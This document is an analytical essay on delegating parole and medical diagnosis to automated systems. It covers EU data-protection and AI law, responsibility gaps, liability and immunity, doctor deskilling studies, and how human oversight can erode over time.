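Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

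Health data have stronger protection, so a decision based on them requires either the patient's explicit consent or a law that allows the decision for reasons of substantial public interest. The contract exception is not enough. A European hospital therefore could not choose on its own authority to have software diagnose patients without a doctor.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, shows how hard it can be to say who made a decision. A German woman was refused a loan after the lender received negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her her credit score and roughly how it was calculated, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The lender could not explain the score either, because it did not know the factors or weights.

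Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, reports that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains.

The GDPR does not cover prisons and courts when they carry out criminal penalties. A separate EU directive covers them and bans harmful decisions based solely on automated processing unless a law authorises them with safeguards, including a right to human intervention. If courts read the directive as the CJEU read Article 22, a parole board that nearly always followed a score could not escape the ban by having a member sign each decision. The ban would be much less likely to apply to a board that often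 departed from its forecasts, as Pennsylvania's did.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates the tools as well as the decisions. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. A system that assesses a prisoner's risk using broader evidence, such as verified facts about his crimes, is usually legal but classed as "high-risk". Most diagnostic AI that needs outside approval as a medical device is also classed as high-risk.

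Developers of high-risk systems will have to tell buyers what the system is for, how accurate it is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. Buyers will have to assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". These duties cover much of what a delegator must know, but they do not apply yet because a 2026 amendment postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new dates.

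| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including those for law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, also lists a deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date applied to systems already on the market, so prisons may keep using an existing tool for years before it has to comply.

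The amendment also weakened a duty already in force, which required organisations that supply or use AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Cooley explains that the Commission and member states are now to "support and facilitate" staff training. The lack of harmonised technical standards was a fair reason to delay some rules, but a weaker one for relaxing a requirement that staff understand the software they use.

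Many parole tools may fall outside the Act. It covers software that infers how to produce its output, so it probably excludes a points worksheet whose rules people wrote by hand, even though such a worksheet can be just as effective as a neural network at keeping someone in prison.

### Nobody fully understands human experts either

Patients let surgeons operate on them without knowing how a surgeon's brain reaches a decision. Moor pointed out that we usually judge other people's competence from their performance, with little idea of what goes on inside them. If performance is enough to judge a doctor's competence, it seems unfair to demand more of a machine.

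Patients trust surgeons without knowing how their brains work, which is a good argument against requiring anyone to understand a machine's inner workings. But patients don't rely on a surgeon's record alone. She has passed examinations, worked for years under supervision and holds a licence that a medical board can take away. Her training also covers far more than the task at hand, so she has some general knowledge to fall back on if something unexpected happens during the operation. A colleague can also ask why she ruled out an infection and learn whether she considered it at all, whereas an LLM may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its answer.

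These safeguards are weaker than they sound. A licence shows that a doctor once met a minimum standard, but it doesn't show how often she misses a cancer, and few patients could find that out. A program can be tested on 10,000 old scans in a day, which gives a more precise estimate of its error rate than exists for most doctors. A hospital would be applying a double standard if it refused such a program for being hard to understand but knew nothing about its own radiologists' accuracy.

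The objection is even stronger in parole, because board members need no professional licence and the reasons they give a prisoner's lawyer may be no more reliable than a machine's.

A delegator can trust a machine it doesn't understand, provided the machine has an equivalent of medical training: an independent test, a period of supervision, limits on its tasks and someone with the power to withdraw it. The testing must be stricter than a new doctor's because a fault in a program can affect every hospital that uses it on the same day, whereas a doctor with a bad habit harms her own patients.

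### A say for the people affected

Someone with authority and competence could still ignore the people a decision affects. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 working paper from Vienna's Institute for Advanced Studies, Robert Braun argues that delegation is a political question. In his view, people spend too much effort on making algorithms ethical and too little on when, why and how to delegate to them. He cites research showing that people who delegate end up worse off when they are overconfident. He wants a more open process that includes those affected.

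Prisoners benefit from a lenient score and victims may want a strict one, so neither group should have a veto. But both can help with questions that statisticians cannot answer alone, such as where to set the threshold. They may also notice faults that officials miss or ignore. Ewert asked whether the tools worked for Indigenous people 18 years before the Supreme Court ordered that this be checked. He has since written about the case in a book chapter, *Cookie-Cutter Corrections*, and criticises "the Assumption of Homogeneity" in its subtitle.

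Patients can have a more direct say by refusing to let AI diagnose them or plan their treatment. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (2020) defend this right in *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence*, partly because these systems can be opaque and biased, and partly because a doctor helps patients work out what they want. In related work, they argue that patients who want to contest an AI diagnosis need to know how the system uses their data, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between it and the doctors.

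Patients can't refuse the use of AI in their care if they don't know about it, and US law gives them limited help in finding out. Glenn Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that doctors would generally not be liable for failing to mention that AI had helped them choose a treatment. California requires clinical messages written by generative AI to include a notice saying so and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed clinician has read the message first.

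Hospitals have good reason not to tell patients about every program they use. They use software to sharpen images and check doses, and patients who had to approve each program would soon stop reading the forms. A sensible rule is to tell patients when a program can settle a question that a clinician would otherwise have decided, as it does when it reports a negative retinal scan. The patient should then know that no specialist has looked at the photographs and be able to ask for one who will. A right to refuse the machine gives her little real choice if she has to wait six months for the nearest specialist.

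## Who answers for a wrong decision?

A patient will usually find out if a program missed their cancer, and can then try to sue, but a prisoner wrongly kept in prison because of a risk score will almost never find out. Even if he did, in the United States he could claim damages from almost no one.

Answering for a decision can mean explaining it, taking the blame for it, paying for the harm, or putting it right, which includes both reversing the decision and preventing the next mistake. It is possible to do one of these without another. An insurer can pay a patient without being at fault, a hospital can apologise without being able to explain why its software missed a tumour, and a parole board can explain a refusal at length without ever reversing it.

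### The responsibility gap

Philosophers usually place two conditions on blame, which Trystan Goetze sets out on the Blog of the APA. The person must have controlled what she did and been in a position to know what she was doing. If a driver's brakes fail without warning and he hits someone, he meets neither condition.

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who meets these conditions. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, and so answers for the consequences. Once a machine changes its behaviour with experience, neither its maker nor its operator can predict it, and Matthias thought it would be wrong to hold either responsible. In his view, society could either refuse to use such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

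His argument fits diagnosis better than parole. Most parole scores are fixed formulas, so anyone who knew the weights could work out every prisoner's rating in advance. A neural network that reads scans is less predictable, but the developer can still estimate from testing how many tumours it will miss, though not which ones.

John Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, described a related problem. People who suffer a serious harm often want to see someone punished. A robot is not a fitting target, and if its makers did nothing wrong, they are not fitting targets either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, cite Danaher's warning that the frustrated desire may settle on a scapegoat. They divide Matthias's problem into four gaps:

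- **Culpability.** Nobody deserves blame, because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- **Moral accountability.** People cannot explain their own actions to those affected, as when a doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for her diagnosis.
- **Public accountability.** Citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency, for example because the real discretion has moved to analysts at a private company.
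- **Active responsibility.** The people who design or use a system do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that none of this requires a machine that learns. Large organisations have long had a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a bad result that no one's share seems large enough to justify blame. This describes what happens in parole better than Matthias's argument does.

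### When blame lands on the nearest human

Blame can also fall on someone who does not deserve it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that the human operators of automated systems absorb the blame for failures over which they had little control, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. The title compares these operators to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

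Suppose a radiologist confirms 300 readings a day and sees the program's "clear" before judging each one. Given the experimental findings on automation bias, she will eventually approve a wrong reading. The managers who set the pace could have predicted this, but only her name is on the report. Utah's agreement with Doctronic shields doctors from part of this risk.

### The sceptics

Some philosophers think there is no gap. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Johannes Himmelreich (2019) rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over the harm an autonomous weapon does. He argues that people can be responsible because they are in command, even if they do not make each decision. By the same reasoning, a hospital manager who replaces radiologists with a program controls whether patients are exposed to its errors. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard (2021)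 argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technologies, as it has to other changes.

In *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra argues that doctors can use a diagnostic model accountably without being able to explain its reasoning. Mishra divides accountability into responsibility, good conduct and redress. A hospital that tests a program, monitors it and compensates the people it harms might do well on good conduct and redress even if nobody can explain why the program misread a particular scan.

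The sceptics are right about deliberate choices. Someone who installs a program knowing that it misses 5% of cancers cannot plead ignorance when it misses one. The sceptics' argument is weaker when each person made a defensible decision and the harm came from those decisions combined. For such cases, Goetze usefully suggests that developers and users could take responsibility for a system they put into use, without anyone first having to prove that they were at fault. Parents do something similar when they apologise for what their child has done and try to repair the damage, even if they could not have prevented it. It is less clear why developers and users would take responsibility when an admission might make them lose a lawsuit.

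### A prisoner wrongly kept in

Suppose a state buys a risk score from a company, and a statute allows parole hearings only for low-risk prisoners. A 52-year-old man has eight years left of a long sentence for burglary. The state once revoked his parole for missing a curfew, and the score counts any revoked parole heavily against a prisoner, so he gets a moderate rating and no hearing. The board would have released him, and he would never have committed another crime.

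The developer chose to give the revocation so much weight, but it can reply that the score predicts well on average and that it never asked anyone to make the rating binding. The corrections department, which bought the score, is at fault if it never checked how the score treats people like him. The official who sent the letter had no power to do anything else, and the parole board never saw the case. Legislators made the rating binding, so they seem the most responsible, but each cast only one vote among many and relied on the department's assurances. An insurer pays only if someone it covers is legally liable.

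In practice nobody will have this argument, because nobody will know that there was a mistake. Suppose that 1,000 men with the same rating are refused parole, and that 600 of them would have stayed out of trouble if released at once. Years later, researchers may find that most of the 1,000 were not rearrested after serving their full terms, but they still cannot tell which men were harmless when they were refused parole. Our prisoner leaves at 60 and lives quietly, as we would also expect if he had been dangerous at 52 and had grown out of it.

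A mistaken release can have a named victim and make the news the same day. After the killings of police officers in Pennsylvania, the state's parole system was reviewed. No one orders a review when a harmless man stays in prison. Officials therefore have much more reason to fear releasing a dangerous prisoner than keeping a harmless one, and a high risk score gives them a respectable reason to refuse parole.

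The prisoner can realistically find only factual errors, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else. He would need to know how the formula works to show that the formula itself is wrong.

### Secret scores in court

Eric Loomis tried to get that information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes how prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three scales. The judge cited the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when he ruled out probation. Loomis got six years in prison, followed by five under supervision.

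Northpointe kept the weights secret, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the company had calculated it. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge. He could check the 21 questions and answers it listed, such as how often police had arrested him, and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. The court upheld his sentence, subject to the limits and written warnings described earlier.

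That reply lets a defendant correct the inputs but not the formula. If the report lists 12 arrests and there were only 10, he can say so, though he cannot tell whether the error affected his score. If all 12 are real and the formula gives them too much weight, he has no way to show it. Loomis's expert witness testified that the sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

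The trial judge also said that he would have passed the same sentence without the score. If he was wrong, the score made the sentence harsher on grounds that Loomis could not test. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in her concurrence in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* that judges must put on record a meaningful process of reasoning about such tools, which would make a claim like the trial judge's easier to assess. Loomis took the question of secrecy to the US Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case in 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

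People applying for parole have weaker rights than people awaiting sentence. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Jose Rodriguez vs. Massachusetts Parole Board* (2022) concerned a man serving life for a rape he committed at 16. He had fled to California before his retrial and was convicted of two more sexual offences there. By his fourth parole hearing, in 2019, he had completed a treatment programme, and an expert thought he no longer posed a significant risk of sexual reoffending, largely because of his age. The board denied him parole. It had used the LS/CMI, the questionnaire also used in West Virginia's parole guidelines.

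The tool rated Rodriguez high-risk, according to EPIC's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Sidesteps Important Algorithmic Justice Issue* (2022). EPIC, a privacy group that supported him in court, says the board would not explain the rating or reveal whether anyone had checked that the tool worked for people imprisoned when young. Rodriguez argued that the tool was inappropriate, but the court held that this fell "outside the scope of our review."

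The court would ask only whether the board had considered his youth at the time of the crime, because the state constitution gives people sentenced to life as juveniles a meaningful chance of release. Each of them is entitled to court review of only one refusal. The court found that the board's written reasons met the legal minimum, "if only barely". It also repeated that Massachusetts prisoners have no federal right to due process when they apply for parole, since state law gives them no expectation of release.

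The court did not decide whether the tool was accurate or the secrecy lawful, and its approach leaves applicants like Rodriguez with no obvious place to raise either question. In 2023 the same court called a refusal of *medical* parole arbitrary because officials had not carried out a standardised risk assessment (Ankney, 2024, *Massachusetts High Court Calls Denial of Prisoner's Medical Parole without Risk Assessment*). Medical parole has its own rules, but the court will enforce a requirement to use a tool, while an ordinary applicant cannot get it to examine whether the tool works. Canada's Supreme Court took nearly the opposite approach in *Ewert* by making the prison service check whether its tools work.

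### Immunity

Even a prisoner who could prove that a parole board's refusal was careless would struggle to win damages, because US courts generally give board members absolute immunity for decisions to grant or refuse parole, much as they do judges. Legislators have similar protection for the laws they pass.

Immunity can also protect officials from lawsuits over crimes committed by people they release. In *Martinez v. California* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld a state law that prevented the family of a murdered 15-year-old girl from recovering damages from the officials who had paroled her killer. He had left prison five months before the murder.

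The usual defence of immunity is that boards afraid of lawsuits would refuse parole to almost everyone. This is a good reason to protect a member's judgement about a particular prisoner, but a much weaker reason to protect a department that never tested its score, because the threat of a lawsuit would only encourage the department to run the test.

Developers have some protection too. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the developer of the Public Safety Assessment after a defendant released before trial allegedly killed her son. A federal appeals court held that the assessment was not a "product" under New Jersey's product liability law, so her claim failed.

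### A cancer missed by an autonomous reader

Suppose a hospital uses a program like ChestLink, which can report a normal chest X-ray without a radiologist. A 58-year-old woman has a persistent cough. The program reports her X-ray as normal, and nobody checks it. Eleven months later she coughs up blood, and a scan shows lung cancer that has spread. A radiologist then looks at the original X-ray and sees a shadow.

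This mistake is discovered because the disease progressed and the image still exists. But some medical errors stay as hidden as the one in the prisoner's case. A woman who has surgery for a tumour that would never have harmed her will probably believe that screening saved her life.

#### Malpractice

To win a malpractice claim, a patient generally has to show that a doctor gave worse care than a competent colleague would have, and that this caused the harm. A doctor who meets the standard of care is therefore unlikely to be liable for a bad result, whatever the AI recommended, according to Justia Verdict's *The Physician's Conundrum*. If using AI becomes the standard, malpractice law could add to automation bias, because doctors may feel compelled to follow the AI even when they disagree, for fear of being sued if they are wrong.

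In this case no radiologist read the X-ray, so none can be accused of reading it carelessly. The woman's own doctor probably acted reasonably in relying on the report, unless he ignored a cough that went on for months. She has a stronger case against the hospital, which a court could find negligent if it never tested the program on its own patients or ignored warnings about it. If the hospital did everything properly, she may have no malpractice claim against anyone, even though the program misread her X-ray.

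She also has to prove that the delay caused her harm. If the cancer had already spread at the time of the X-ray, the eleven-month delay may have made no difference. If her chance of surviving five years fell from 60% to 30%, the delay did serious harm, but she cannot prove that she would have been among the 60% who survive.

#### Europe's new product liability rules

The developer is the most important target for liability claims under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which expressly treats software as a product. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial update may bring an older product under the new ones. This could soon matter for medical AI, which developers update often.

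Liability is strict, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains. The injured person must show a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that anyone was at fault. For the woman with lung cancer, a claim would work like this:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential.
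2. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the program was defective.
3. If she establishes a defect, and her injury is of a kind that typically results from it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
4. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.
5. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

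Loomis could not see the weights because the company kept them secret. Under the directive, if a company refused a court's order to disclose such information, the court would presume that its product was defective. The developer also cannot use a contract to limit its liability to patients, or pay them less because a third party, such as their doctor, contributed to the harm.

The hardest question is what counts as a defect. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and if the product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider whether it failed in that purpose. A program with a sensitivity of 95% misses one cancer in 20 even when it works as advertised. A patient could argue that any missed cancer is such a failure. A developer would reply that nobody is entitled to expect perfection, especially from a program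 that misses fewer cancers than radiologists do. Courts will have to settle this, and much of the directive's value to patients depends on what they decide.

Matthias's gap also remains in one of the directive's defences, which frees a developer from liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence should rarely succeed when a developer failed to test its program on, say, older X-ray machines, but it has a better chance when a network fails in a way that no known test would have found. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it.

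Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December. With less than four months left, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven in the early stages, and five, including Spain and Greece, with no known progress. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany has since finished too, publishing its act on 27 October, and that German courts can also order disclosure from third parties such as suppliers and regulators. But these third parties can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and their failure to disclose does not create a presumption that the product was defective.

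The directive would do little for the prisoner. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not loss of liberty, so he could claim only if imprisonment had made him ill. If a government built the score for its own use, the directive may not apply, because it covers only products supplied or first used in the course of a commercial activity.

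#### The proposal that failed

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in September 2022 for claims based on fault. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* explains that the proposal would have created a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault caused the harm. It would also have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. These rules could have helped people whose losses product liability does not cover, if national law already compensated such losses.

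In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). One parliamentary committee later called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). Europeans who have to prove fault therefore still depend on national rules.

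### Which remedy closes which gap?

| Remedy | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Payment when nobody was careless | Blame, and harms outside the law's list |
| Compulsory insurance | Payment when the liable party has no money | Cases in which nobody is liable |
| Duty to give reasons | Explanation, which addresses the moral and public accountability gaps | Whether the reasons are accurate |
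| Appeal to a human | A way to put one decision right | Errors that the person affected cannot detect |
| Incident reporting | Prevention, which addresses the active responsibility gap | Harm already done |

None of these identifies anyone to blame when everyone behaved reasonably. That matters less than Danaher suggests, as long as victims get compensation and an honest explanation. Punishing someone who did nothing wrong would only create a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure they had little control over.

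Goetze notes that Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of computer ethics, proposed strict liability for software in the 1990s, comparing its developers to the makers of hazardous materials. It might be affordable to go further than the EU directive and pay compensation for every missed cancer, even when the software has no defect. Suppose a program reads 100,000 X-rays, 200 of which show cancer, and misses ten of the cancers. If each miss costs €200,000 in compensation, the total is €2 million, or €20 per X-ray. An insurer could charge the developer that amount, and a developer that halved its misses would pay half as much.

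One objection to requiring compensation for every cancer an AI misses, but only for radiologists' careless misses, is that it would give radiologists an unfair advantage. If an AI missed 10 of 200 cancers and radiologists missed 20, hospitals might still use radiologists because they were cheaper to insure, and ten more patients would go undiagnosed. A fund that paid for every serious miss, whether by an AI or a radiologist, would remove that advantage but cost more.

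Insurance helps least where the law imposes no liability. Requiring the seller of a parole score to buy a policy would do nothing for prisoners who cannot sue the seller. A legislature would first have to create a right to compensation for years spent in prison because of a faulty score, and even then few prisoners could prove their case.

A duty to give reasons would help them more. The man with the missed curfew needs to know only that his rating would have been low without the revoked parole, because he could then explain what happened and ask whether it should have counted so much. A company can disclose this without publishing its weights, although anyone who collected enough such answers could reconstruct a simple formula. That seems a small loss when the formula keeps people in prison. An LLM's stated reasons would need testing before anyone relied on them.

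Giving people reasons for a decision is of little use if they cannot appeal it. An appeal must go to a person who can consider what the score left out and has the authority to depart from it. California's appeals fall short because they can only correct a prisoner's criminal history. The evidence on human reviewers suggests that some appeals will replace a right answer with a wrong one. In parole, that risk is easier to accept when the appeal leads only to a hearing, since the board can still refuse release.

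Incident reporting works well when someone notices the incident. Medical device makers in the United States and the EU must already report deaths and serious injuries their products may have caused. A hospital that discovers a missed cancer can also check whether the program missed others like it. But when a score wrongly keeps someone in prison, the prison has no equivalent event to report.

Parole systems therefore need to look for errors across groups instead of in individual cases. A state could track everyone who leaves prison after being refused parole and publish how many are rearrested, broken down by risk rating and the main facts behind each rating. If men refused only because of a curfew violation were rearrested no more often than men rated low-risk, the state could recall those decisions, as a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes. Everyone still in prison because of a curfew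 violation would get a new hearing without having to prove that his own score was wrong.

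## How could people lose control of these decisions over time?

People lose control of a decision when they can no longer, in practice, notice the machine's errors, change its rule or take the decision back, even though they may still have the legal right to do so. A hospital can switch off its diagnostic software whenever it likes, but it would struggle to take over the diagnoses if it no longer employed anyone who could read the scans. People can lose control without any machine resisting them, through changes in people and institutions that each look reasonable at the time.

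### Doctors who get used to help

The best-known evidence that people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced a program for spotting growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

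| | Three months before, without AI | Three months after, without AI | Three months after, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Without AI, the doctors' detection rate fell by six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI help become less motivated and focused without it. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, and these are the growths that matter most.

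The last column gives a reason for doubt. In earlier trials, programs like this raised the detection rate by about eight points on average, so one would expect the Polish doctors to have done better with AI than they did before they had it. They seem to have done slightly worse, though that difference could be due to chance. Something that affected every examination in the later period, such as different patients or less time, would explain both falls. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already lost some of their unaided skill.

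The centres became busier after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022. They took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), thinks the heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, though they might have changed their habits.

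Later studies are more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. It measured how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres across 5,013 colonoscopies. The rate for experienced doctors was 28.3% before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Neither group was significantly worse after using AI than before.

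The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Both results could therefore be right if doctors relax while AI is available and recover once it is gone. But the Norwegian study was too small to rule out a lasting loss. For experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden a loss.

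The evidence that AI destroys doctors' skill is weak so far. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a Japanese centre, though the practice doctors gained in that time could have hidden one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. AI probably does affect how doctors look for problems, though. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around less when a program was helping them.

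A loss of skill would be harder to detect in a parole board, which has no measure like the adenoma detection rate. Louisiana's board no longer hears most prisoners with moderate or high risk ratings, so new members get little practice in judging them.

### Nothing left to compare the machine with

The Polish figures also show how easily people could lose the ability to check whether a machine helps. Researchers who began a study after the AI arrived would have found a rate of 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it, and concluded that it helped. Only the earlier record raises the possibility that the doctors had done at least as well before they had the AI.

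If doctors always act on a machine's diagnosis, they may never get the evidence they need to correct a consistent mistake. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) examines what happens when new medical data come only from patients whom a machine has diagnosed, and perhaps treated. If the machine always recommends a certain drug for a certain cancer, nobody collects new data on radiation, so nobody learns that radiation would have been better for some patients.

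Hospitals that stopped training radiologists years ago may struggle to switch to new imaging equipment. A radiologist who can recognise a tumour on an old scan will usually recognise it on a sharper one, but a program may need a whole new set of labelled examples, and there may be too few people left to label them. For skin cancer, hospitals could photograph each patient with both the old and the new camera and use the old program's answers to train a new program. Doing the same with CT scans would expose many patients to a second dose of radiation.

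Froomkin and colleagues argue that nobody could be confident that such a system was still good, not that it would necessarily get worse. They accept that human medicine has a milder version of this problem, since doctors can't ethically leave a control group with a deadly disease untreated.

A parole board already lacks outcomes for the prisoners it refuses, and a rule that denies parole based on a risk score removes most of the remaining evidence about whether the score is accurate. Suppose a board hears 1,000 prisoners with a moderate risk rating each year and paroles 200 of them. The state can see how many of the 200 are arrested and judge whether the rating was too harsh. If a moderate rating then rules out parole, the state loses this evidence. It can still study people released at the end of their sentences, but they are older by then, and their results arrive years late.

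### When refusing the machine becomes a legal risk

Doctors might keep their skills and their records but still feel unable to refuse the machine. Froomkin and colleagues, two law professors and a computer scientist, think that American malpractice law could produce this result without anyone intending it:

1. A program becomes clearly better than specialists at some diagnosis. Courts begin to find that a competent hospital would have used it.
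2. Hospitals buy the program and keep their doctors to check it, which costs more than either alone.
3. To save money, hospitals give each doctor more cases to check, until she has time to catch only the most obvious mistakes.
4. A doctor who overrules the program and turns out to be wrong has a weak defence in court, so doctors stop overruling it.
5. Hospitals drop the check, and fewer people train in the specialty.

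Loss of control could start with legal pressure on doctors to use a diagnostic program, as happened with MRI scanners. Early scanners cost about $2 million, plus $1 million to install, yet failing to use one would now often be malpractice. The pressure would come later in states that judge doctors by customary practice, because most of the profession would have to adopt the program first.

The later steps are more speculative. Froomkin and colleagues offer one anecdote, about a cancelled course for technicians, as evidence that hospitals already needed fewer people in radiology. The argument also assumes that the program is demonstrably superior, but few programs are, except at narrow tasks.

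They propose that the legal standard of care should require a doctor to take a meaningful part in the diagnosis. They admit this would be expensive, because hospitals would pay for both the doctor and the program. It could also harm today's patients, because if the program is better than the doctor, the doctor's overrides may add errors. The benefit would go mostly to future patients, who will need doctors able to notice when the program has gone wrong. Asking a sick person to accept a worse diagnosis for the sake of future patients is hard to justify, so it would be better to preserve doctors' skills in some way that doesn't affect that person's diagnosis.

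Members of US parole boards face little legal pressure to follow a risk score, since they are generally immune from damages. But they do face political pressure, because a member who releases someone with a high score will have trouble explaining the decision if that person kills somebody.

### A new use for an old tool

People can also lose track of what a tool does well when they start using it for a new purpose. Louisiana's TIGER score, for example, was a guide to rehabilitation until legislators turned it into a bar on parole. The software may not change, so nothing prompts anyone to test it again.

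It can be harder to notice when a diagnostic program is put to a new use. In the IDx-DR trial, about 24% of the people with usable results had eye disease that needed attention. Among those the program cleared, about one in 23 had it. Suppose a clinic starts using the program on diabetics who complain of blurred vision, and 60% of them have the disease. Even if the program stays just as sensitive and specific, about one in six of the people it clears will now have the disease. A receptionist could cause this by booking the wrong patients, even if the software stays the same.

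TIGER is one well-documented case, so it doesn't show how common such changes are. They should be among the easiest to prevent, since a law or contract can specify the permitted use and require a new test before the tool is used for anything else.

### The same mistake for the same person

Human decision-makers make many mistakes, but they don't all make the same ones. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many institutions rely on the same model or very similar ones. Froomkin and colleagues warn of a "diagnostic monoculture", in which medicine settles on one mechanised approach, with less and less input from doctors.

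A parole example shows why this matters even if the machine is more accurate. Suppose 1,000 harmless prisoners each have up to three hearings. A new panel sits at each hearing and wrongly refuses 30% of the prisoners it sees. A risk score wrongly refuses only 10%, but it uses facts that don't change, so it refuses the same people each time.

| Harmless prisoners refused | Changing panels | Fixed score |
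|---|---|---|
| At the first hearing | 300 | 100 |
| At the first two hearings | 90 | 100 |
| At all three hearings | 27 | 100 |
| Total wrongful refusals | 417 | 300 |

The score causes fewer wrongful refusals overall but leaves almost four times as many harmless people with no way to get parole. Real panels would do worse than this comparison assumes, because they read the same files and often share the same prejudices, so their mistakes overlap too. A state might still reasonably use the score, provided that people repeatedly refused because of it can seek parole by a route that doesn't depend on it.

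If many hospitals use the same diagnostic program, second opinions could become worthless. A woman who doubts a program's finding that her X-ray is clear may go to another hospital. If that hospital uses the same program, she will probably get the same answer and feel reassured, even if it is wrong. To get an independent opinion, she would need to know which program each hospital uses. Froomkin and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they don't measure how often patients meet the same error twice.

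### Drift

A machine can also become less accurate because the world changes, which engineers call concept drift. A score based on data about prisoners released ten years ago may mislead a board if police have since changed whom they arrest, or if a new drug treatment has made relapse less common. Froomkin and colleagues note that the danger is greatest when the outcome comes long after the prediction.

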